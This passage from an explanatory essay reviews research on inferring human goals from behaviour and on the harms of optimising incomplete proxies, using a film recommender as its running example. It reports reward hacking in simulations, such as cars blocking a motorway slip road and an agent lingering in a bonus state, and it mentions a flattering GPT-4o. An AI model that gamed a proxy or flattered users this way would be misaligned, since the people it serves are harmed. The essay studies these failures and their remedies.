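In their proof, the value of a comedy can depend on which button led to it. If a service assumes that a comedy is worth the same however she reaches it, her ordinary choices between films will resolve the ambiguity. Watching her use both versions of the button would also help. If the average value is 5 at even odds and 9 at nine to one, the two outcomes must be worth 10 and 0. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments.

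Comparisons can reveal more than behaviour. If people compare sequences of events and make more mistakes when the values are close, an unlimited number of answers would determine the reward for every step that can occur. With β equal to 1, someone who chooses one film over another 73% of the time values it more by 1, and someone who chooses it 88% of the time values it more by 2. A person who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of their preferences. This advantage of noisy answers depends on people making mistakes at the rates the formula gives.

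### A person who always picks A

These results assume that the service knows how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all her biases and lapses. An explanation of her behaviour is any pair with

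*p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The one-line proof is to let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function.

Suppose somebody always picks A over B. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How she chooses | What a helper should give her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
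| A maximiser who likes A | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | A |
| A minimiser who likes B | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option | B |
| A creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes A regardless | Either |

Changing the odds on a button won't show which explanation is right, because each can account for her behaviour in every environment. Caution doesn't help much either. If getting the wrong item means a loss of 1 for her, a helper that always gives A or always gives B risks that full loss. A coin toss cuts the expected loss to one half, and no other policy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from work by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

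Mathematicians know many results of this kind, and the usual escape is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this fails. They measure the complexity *K* of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that fits must yield the policy when one applies the planner to the reward, and a very short program can do the applying. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The creature of habit is just the policy with a reward of zero attached, which means that

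*K*(habit, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

for every explanation (*p*, *R*) that fits, where *c* is a small constant. Habit is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The same reasoning applies to a maximiser whose only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what the policy prescribes.

Simplicity is also no help in telling a goal from its opposite. Negating both the reward and the planner turns the maximiser who likes A into a minimiser who dislikes A, and the two minus signs add very little complexity.

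A sensible account of a person is probably much longer than one that explains her actions as habit, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. That strength can vary with the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Under the usual form of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. If the sensible account were 100 bits longer, the odds against it would be 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and no observation could change them, because both accounts predict everything she does.

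Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They concede that the whole result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on the unproved step, and it is enough to show that we can't infer what somebody wants from simplicity alone.

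Asking the person what she wants would not show which explanation of her behaviour is correct. A complete policy already includes everything she would say if asked, so each explanation covers her answers too. For example, if the explanation is that she acts out of habit, then she also says "I like A" out of habit.

Inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose, which the record doesn't supply, just as the click log didn't supply the rate of accidental clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even the weak assumption that people tend to choose what they like, and like some things more than others, is enough to dismiss both the minimiser and the creature of habit. But it gives the wrong answer about the pantry owner who ate whatever Doritos were within reach, so a useful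 assumption also has to include where people go wrong.

### Small errors in the model of the person

Any assumption about how preferences produce behaviour will be at least slightly false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of this process would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Errors in the assumption matter less to a company that only wants to imitate people, since a false goal can still produce a good imitation. For a service that tries to learn what people want, it matters whether a small error in the assumption leads to a small error in the inferred goal.

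In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers show that it often doesn't. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. A wrong value of β is harmless, because it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. But if the discount rate γ is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of any mistake about how actions lead to outcomes, such as the odds behind the surprise button.

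A small error in the assumed discount rate can make a good choice look bad, because behaviour doesn't show exactly when rewards arrive. Suppose a viewer gains 1 from opening a feed of clips and leaves at the next step. A service that assumes a discount rate of γ = 0.90 can't tell her from somebody who gains 901 on opening the feed and loses 1,000 on leaving, because 901 − 0.90 × 1,000 is also 1. But if her discount rate is actually 0.91, the second reward values the visit at 901 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −9. A service that had inferred the second reward would keep her away from a feed she likes. With larger numbers, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

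Skalse and Abate also show that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to large changes in the inferred reward. For example, a person who picks comedies 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who picks them 49.9% of the time, but the two would have opposite preferences under a Boltzmann-rational model. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards without regard to how strong a preference is, so they count this as a complete reversal, even though neither person may care much which film she gets.

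These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary algorithms usually fail. Most algorithms would choose a gain of 1 over a gain of 901 followed by a loss of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the permitted rewards might avoid some of these problems, provided the true reward is still among them.

Errors about real people are often much larger than 0.01. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe several in a post on the Alignment Forum. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk. If a woman keeps forgetting her passwords, an algorithm analysing her keystrokes may infer that she enjoys resetting them. In both cases, the algorithm wrongly attributes behaviour caused by ignorance or forgetfulness to a desire.

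They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the algorithm has to infer how much she values finishing. A fully rational person would either start on the first day or never start. One model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise, so after she relaxes for six days, it assigns a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she writes it on the last day, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns almost to where it began. A second model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

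When someone follows a long plan, a model can predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about her goals. Suppose she does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model that represents her as enjoying boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100. A model that has her goal right but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off along the way is right on only 98. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore mean choosing the one that is wrong about her motives.

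Click logs have one advantage over books and videos, because a server can store exactly what was on the screen and what the person did. But they mostly cover what people do online, so a log may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam. Steinhardt and Evans add that companies often have short snapshots of many people rather than a long record of each. With only snapshots, it can be hard to tell whether two viewers who do different things on Monday have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

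### Inferences that people make well

The same theorem applies to people watching each other, yet they often agree about what somebody is trying to do. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people short animations of a figure moving through a maze towards one of several objects, and asked at various points which object it was heading for. They compared the answers with the output of a program that applied Bayes' rule on the assumption that the figure was roughly rational.

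Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and a figure would take a particular step with probability 0.8 if it wanted A and 0.3 if it wanted B. After one such step, the probability that it wants A is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73,

and after two it is 0.88. Programs of this kind matched people's average judgements closely, especially when they allowed for a figure that changes its mind.

These experiments compared the program's inferences with human judgements. A dot in a maze has no goal, so close agreement means that the program attributes goals as people do, including any mistakes people share. The experiments still bear directly on the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from people's agreement about each other's motives that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Inverse planning is an attempt to write some of those assumptions down.

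Scientists have also become better at predicting what people will do once their goals are known. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews contests to predict which gambles people choose when playing for real money. In 2015, with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no built-in psychological theory did better than every existing theory, though a model that combined several classic theories could match it with less data.

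Gambles suit this research because the payoffs are known and hardly anyone doubts the normative assumption that people prefer more money to less. No one can list the payoffs of an evening spent watching films in the same way. A network can also predict choices directly without containing any estimate of what people want.

If scientists did have a good model of people's irrationality, irrational behaviour might reveal more about people's goals than rational behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases in small random environments. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and a program that knew exactly how she was biased tried to infer which one from up to 30 of her actions. For every bias except one modelled on loss aversion, the program was more accurate at some strength of the bias than it was for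 a perfectly rational person.

Their driving example shows why. A rational driver behaves the same way in a certain situation whether she prefers high or low speeds, so watching her doesn't reveal her preference. Watching a short-sighted driver does, because the mistake she makes depends on her preference. She starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

The benefit disappears if the program has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the results could be worse than making no inference. With 64 equally likely rewards, a program that ignores the evidence gives the true reward a probability of 1/64. The misled programs could give it a lower probability, because they became confident in the wrong reward.

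Chan and colleagues also found some evidence that assuming the right type of bias, even without its exact strength, worked better than assuming noisy rationality. This looks more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems but is compatible with them, because the theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions, whereas the simulations averaged over a short list that contained nothing like a gain of 901 followed by a loss of 1,000. A designer who can make a short list that includes the right reward function has already solved a good part of the problem.

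The researchers used simulated people because nobody could have scored the program on real ones. To check an inference about a real person's reward, researchers must already know that reward, and they would have to learn it from what she does or says.

### Getting people to answer as the model expects

If a model doesn't fit people, researchers can also try to change people's behaviour to match it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with people who compared short clips of a driving game. The vehicle in the game loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

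Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In one clip, it takes three moves to collect three coins and ends up eight moves from the goal. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing. The usual model assumes that people add up the points in each clip, which gives 0 for the coins and −3 for the direct route, so it predicts that 95% of answers will favour the coins. But people may instead judge each clip by the best total the vehicle can still reach. That total is 45 after the direct route (−3 so far plus 48 still available) and 42 after the coins (0 plus 42). On this model, 95% of answers will favour the direct route, so a program that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret almost every answer.

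The researchers tried three remedies. Showing people the relevant totals brought their answers close to either model, but a designer can do this only if the rewards are already known. Training people to judge clips in a particular way worked about as well, but when they had to apply the training to a new game, their answers no longer matched one model, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question also moved answers towards the intended model, though the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

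This approach satisfies the theorem's condition by making the assumption true. The rules of chess do the same when they require players to announce that they are only straightening a piece. The approach suits paid raters, who can agree to follow instructions, but is much less useful for people watching films at home, who haven't agreed to behave according to a model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that their three models mostly coincide when raters judge single answers, which is still the usual practice in training language models.

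### Motives from screen recordings

Language models have changed what programs can try to infer from records of behaviour. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reads several days of screenshots or chat messages and infers the reasons for a person's actions. They cite the inversion problem as their reason for building it.

The system first turns the raw material into plain observations, such as "Amy asked for a rewrite and then said it was too pretentious". A model then looks for groups of observations that recur or conflict, and writes a short statement of the motive that might connect each group, along with its evidence. These statements become the input for the next round, so later conclusions can draw on several days at once. An observation can belong to several groups, and the motive it supports depends on what the model groups it with. Zhao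 and colleagues give the example of a user juggling administrative tasks, which suggests a tendency to overcommit when it appears next to extra volunteering, but "productive procrastination" when it appears next to a list of unfinished, more urgent work.

Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of the results on a scale from −3 to 3. The system averaged 1.17 for depth, meaning how far a statement explains behaviour instead of describing it, and an earlier method averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the system averaged 1.30 and the earlier method 1.72. Zhao and colleagues say that the system gained depth without sacrificing accuracy, which is generous, since its average accuracy rating was 0.42 lower. In another test, an agent that used these inferences watched 12 people's computers for at least four days and proposed ways to help. Its proposals met people's underlying needs significantly better than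 a baseline's and were just as useful in the short run.

Ratings are a reasonable test of whether help is welcome but a weak test of whether an explanation is true. One of the paper's examples of a deep statement is that Amy prefers a particular writing program because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. She might accept this because it is right, or because it is flattering and hard to disprove. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students identical personality sketches that they believed were individual, and on average they rated the sketches as highly accurate. A useful control would be to show participants some statements inferred from other people's screens. If they rated those almost as highly, their ratings would be weak evidence that the statements about them were accurate.

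Studies that infer a person's immediate task have a firmer standard. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch et al., 2024) used recordings of people carrying out instructions on phones and websites. A model had to state the goal from the recording, and the researchers checked whether its description paraphrased the instruction. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people. Those models are now old, so the gap may well have closed. The test is still good because the researchers chose the goal and know what it was. It doesn't show whether a model can infer motives, though, since a participant who books a flight because somebody told her to may have no wish to travel.

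### Whether human writing supplies the missing assumptions

Language models learn from novels, advice columns, court reports and arguments between friends, all of which contain many explanations of why people did things. If a man walks to a café and finds it closed, a model trained on such text will hardly ever suggest that he wanted it to be closed. The model seems to have acquired the assumptions that, according to the theorem, nobody can infer from behaviour.

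Strictly, the theorem still applies, since writing is behaviour too. Somebody who writes "he wanted a coffee" could be acting from habit, and a complete record of everything humanity has written would fit that explanation. The difference comes from deciding to treat such sentences as mostly true. No amount of text can justify that decision, but it is a single assumption, and far more plausible than a designer's guess at a discount rate. Given that assumption, the text supplies a great deal of detail about where people tend to go wrong. The sensible account of a person was so long because of this detail, and no designer could write it all out by hand.

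A model can also learn common but false explanations. The New York courts assumed that people who missed their hearings had chosen to stay away, until a redesigned form showed that some would have come if the original had been clearer. Before then, much of what people wrote about missed hearings probably contained the same mistake.

Researchers could check a model's assumptions by extending the tests with assigned tasks to also give people false beliefs and bad habits. For example, they could send participants to a café, tell some of them the wrong opening hours, and see whether the model can infer both the goal and the mistake from their movements. Because the researchers would know both, they could score the planner and the reward separately. This would measure how well the model infers errors that researchers thought to arrange, though real errors may be less clear-cut.

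Another check would test the model on changes that have known effects but don't appear in its training data. Given the records of people who missed court under the old form, a model that had correctly inferred why should predict roughly how many would come if the date were easier to find, whereas one that treated them all as defiant would predict no change. A correct prediction wouldn't rule out every odd explanation, since a sufficiently contrived minimiser would respond to the new form in the same way. But it would show that the model can distinguish people who didn't know the date from people who were unwilling to come, which is usually what a helper needs to know.

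Agreement with human judges is the easiest check to run, but it is also the easiest to misread. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model trained mostly on American writing could agree almost perfectly with American judges while misinterpreting an Indian user's behaviour, and training it on more American writing would just make it more confident. Researchers would need judges from both countries and would have to decide whose explanation to count as correct when the judges disagreed.

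## When optimising an incomplete objective does harm

Nobody can write down every assumption that links behaviour to goals, so an objective learned from traces will nearly always be wrong about something. It may still be useful. For example, one of the simulated film services overstated its success but still did better than random lists. A designer therefore needs to know when pursuing a flawed objective leaves people worse off than before.

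### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. Most people know a shorter version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who understand a subject usually do better in its exam, so marks are a fair guide to understanding. But if enough depends on the marks, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding.

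The law is a tendency, and Karwowski and colleagues measured how often it holds in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They chose a true reward at random, made proxies by mixing it with another random reward in different proportions, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Experiments with random rewards on a grid are a poor guide to how often this happens to a film service, but they show that optimising a wrong objective doesn't always do harm.

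They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. Optimising a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

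### What happens to the features a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out part of what people care about. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes. People want more of each attribute, but every attribute uses up some of a limited resource. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

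Their first theorem shows that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at the lowest value it can take. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that they start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. The designers optimise revenue and engagement quality, the easiest to measure. At first the service can use spare resources to raise revenue to 3.5, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, raising both revenue and engagement quality requires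 reducing diversity or well-being. By the end, revenue and engagement quality are at 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total is 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, each pair eventually left overall value lower than it had been at the start.

The theorem assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources that can raise the proxy, which isn't true of every omitted attribute. A film service may not measure subtitle quality, but worse subtitles would reduce viewing time because viewers who can't follow a film will stop watching. The omitted attributes at risk are those that compete with the measured ones, as sleep competes with viewing time.

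### One proxy from two starting points

Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always harmful overall. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), shows this with a world that has only two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to states where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. If the world starts at (3, 3) and the system uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty, it passes through these states:

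| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Each unit of beauty the system gives up adds less happiness than the one before, falling from 0.42 for the first unit to 0.08 for the last. The system makes even the last trade because the proxy assigns no value to beauty.

Now suppose the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4. The system again ends at (4.25, 0), so true value rises slightly, to about 4.25. It would have reached 6 if the system had stopped when spare resources ran out, but people are still better off than if nobody had optimised anything.

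Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general condition for harm, which they call compactness, doesn't distinguish these cases. It concerns the states that reach a given level of true value within the available resources, ignoring the features' lower limits. Compactness roughly requires that, for every such level, however low, moving far enough in any direction through these states would either exceed the resources or bring true value below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if fully optimising any incomplete proxy would push true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

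Neth argues that the condition is too weak because of that proviso. His example satisfies compactness, yet optimisation from (2, 2) does no harm, since beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, the system would end with a true value of 3.29, and people would be worse off than at the start. Compactness holds in both versions, so a designer can't use it to tell which one applies.

He also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor. Suppose somebody rescales true value as

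1 / (1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)),

which puts every state between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better. Optimising happiness from (3, 3) still makes things worse, taking the rescaled value from 0.998 to 0.986. But compactness now fails, since every affordable state has a value above zero. There is surely a limit to how bad an evening of films can be, and a film service can still make people's evenings worse.

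Neth proposes two conditions instead. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that every state with the highest possible true value has more than the minimum amount of some feature the proxy omits. When this condition is met, fully optimising the proxy can't reach the best state. His example meets it wherever the world starts, because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. In the example, a state without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance guarantees that full optimisation ends in a worse state than the current one.

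This is a better account of when harm occurs, but it comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. According to the theorem, the omitted feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance is the condition that any such state would be worse. It is hard to establish that this condition holds for a particular service, and someone who knows only the proxy can't do so. Neth finds it plausible wherever the world is already "somewhat well-rounded". That favours more caution with a service people already like than with one that serves them badly. Both conditions describe only the end of the process, not how soon the damage begins.

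### Proxies that merely correlate with the target

In Neth's example, happiness is part of true value, so gaining some without losing any beauty is always an improvement. But a viewer doesn't want clicks for their own sake, and an extra one may not benefit her at all.

This can make the loss worse. Suppose the resource limit is the same, but *x* is enjoyment, the only thing the viewer cares about, and *y* is clicks, the proxy. If enjoyment and clicks compete for resources, full optimisation ends with clicks at 4.25 and enjoyment at zero. In the earlier case, the proxy was part of true value, so at least that part survived.

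In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy good if it correlates with the true reward in the situations produced by a "base policy", some familiar way of behaving. They call it hackable if fully optimising it can lead to less true reward than the base policy achieves. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The target is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. Cars that optimise average speed learn to block the slip road to a motorway, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving freely but stops the drivers behind them from ever joining it.

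Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation contained no warning about it. This suggests keeping the new policy close to the base policy. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let *D* measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. (*D* is the chi-squared divergence, which becomes large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did.) Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

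true gain ≥ (1/*r*) [ proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) *D*) ],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. If *r* is 0.8, *D* is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the system then raises the proxy to 1.1 by behaving much more unusually, so that *D* is 4, the bound drops to −0.125 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

The table shows the true reward in three of their simulations. Scores closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

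| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, kept close to base | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Developers of chat assistants already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares individual actions instead of the situations they lead to. The insulin simulation shows why this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the base policy, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

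Calculating the bound requires *r*, a correlation with the true reward that a designer can't calculate from traces alone. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that earned the most true reward, a choice that requires measuring that reward. A film service could estimate *r* by asking a sample of viewers about films that its current recommender had shown them. That estimate would be enough for the theorem, which uses only the correlation on the current recommender's lists.

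A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that equals the true reward except at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it adds a small bonus. Suppose an agent earns 100 for reaching the goal but must then wait about 1,000 steps before trying again, while it earns 5 for every step it stays in the intermediate state. The agent will stay there for ever. A service that rewards opening a film's page as well as enjoying the film risks the same mistake, even if it measures enjoyment perfectly.

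### Stopping early

In Neth's example, a system that stopped when true value reached 6.58 would do almost as well as possible. Karwowski and colleagues work out when to stop if the designer can set an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. With the proxy scaled to length 1, the system should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ.

Beyond that point, at least one reward function within the angle θ would start to fall. In Neth's example, the angle between *x* and *x* + *y* is 45°, and its sine is 0.71. While there are spare resources, each unit of movement adds one unit of happiness. At (3.58, 3) the rate drops to 0.55, which is below 0.71, so the system stops there. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10° would let the system continue to about (4.09, 1.58), where true value is 5.67, already less than at the start.

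In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when any candidate reward might fall, while most of the others would still be rising.

A designer can estimate how far a policy has moved by running the system, but the angle depends on the target. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. But more training data won't close the gap between people's ratings and what they want, so the designer would have to rely on expert judgements.

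Neth considers a version that needs less information. Someone watches whether things are getting better or worse, without having to say by how much, and stops the system when they get worse. In his example, full optimisation of happiness falls 2.40 short of the best state, so measuring and optimising true value instead would be worth up to that much. Stopping at 6.58 requires only the more limited information and recovers all but 0.06 of the difference.

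The direction of change can still be hard to see. Neth notes that harm may appear late or have another cause. It may also not show up in the proxy, as happened with the simulated viewer who liked only category 90 and in OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o. Somebody therefore has to check how people are doing with a method that doesn't depend on the proxy.

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained for each extra unit of resource spent on it. In their recommender, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*), so the starting sensitivities are 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement quality, and 0.083 each for diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore a good proxy at first, but they become a bad one after their levels rise above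 those of diversity and well-being.

The remedy is to let the system trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive, hold the others fixed, and then choose a new pair. In the first round, revenue and diversity both move to 4.9, and the total rises from 18 to 19.8. In the second, engagement quality and well-being both move to 5.1, and the total rises to just under the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under their assumptions this procedure always approaches the best state.

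This remedy requires the most knowledge of the target. The designer must know how much each attribute, including well-being, matters at every stage, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call well-being extremely challenging to measure. The system also has to hold the remaining attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody measures them. Neth observes that a designer who could do all this would have little need for a proxy.

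A less demanding approach is to repair the proxy with feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward function isn't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, so a policy that fully optimises it does no worse than the reference policy. The repair adds information the original proxy lacked, and it is only as good as the feedback.

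### Using several proxies

Another approach is to make a system satisfy several measures at once, in the hope that they won't all be wrong in the same way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores. Suppose that three models give an answer 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and that its true reward is 0.45. The average is 0.6, so one model's overestimate can still mislead the system. Taking the lowest score gives 0.4, which doesn't exceed the true reward.

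Using the lowest score from several reward models protects against exaggeration only if at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. Models trained on the same ratings may all make the same mistake. For example, if users pressed a heart to say goodbye, every model may overrate farewells, and then even the lowest score is too high.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a more ambitious version. They treat alignment as generalising from some requirements to others, just as an ordinary learning system has to generalise from some examples to others. Each requirement consists of a way of scoring behaviour, a set of situations, and a threshold for an acceptable score. The designer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on others it hasn't encountered, aiming to minimise the probability that it fails a randomly chosen requirement.

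The thresholds stop success on one requirement from making up for failure on another. Suppose one self-driving model imitates human drivers 0.01 better than another in ordinary conditions, but scores 10 worse in a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 situations. The first model looks better on average, by about 0.009, but it fails if avoiding hazards is a separate requirement. Thresholds also remove the incentive to keep raising a measure that is already good enough. In Neth's world, a system that needed only 3.5 of happiness could leave beauty at 3. But if the designer set the threshold at 4.2, beauty could be no higher than 0.7, so the designer still needs some knowledge of what beauty is worth to choose the threshold.

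Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing is necessary. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a designer wants to detect any system that misses more than 5% of requirements by over 0.1. Testing it on 120 fresh requirements, with 35 examples of each, is enough, because a system that bad would pass all 120 tests at most 5% of the time. They have no comparable general result for training, and leave open how many requirements a system must learn from before it will satisfy new ones.

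Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the population of requirements the designer draws from. They warn that many near-duplicate requirements can leave important aspects of a task unspecified. They suggest using an AI agent to propose requirements, but note that it may share blind spots with the system it is testing.

Writing 120 specific requirements is probably easier than writing one complete objective, and each requirement could include something the log lacks. But if the designer computes all 120 from the same click log, none will show whether the people who clicked were satisfied. Some have to use another source, such as what viewers say when asked the next morning.
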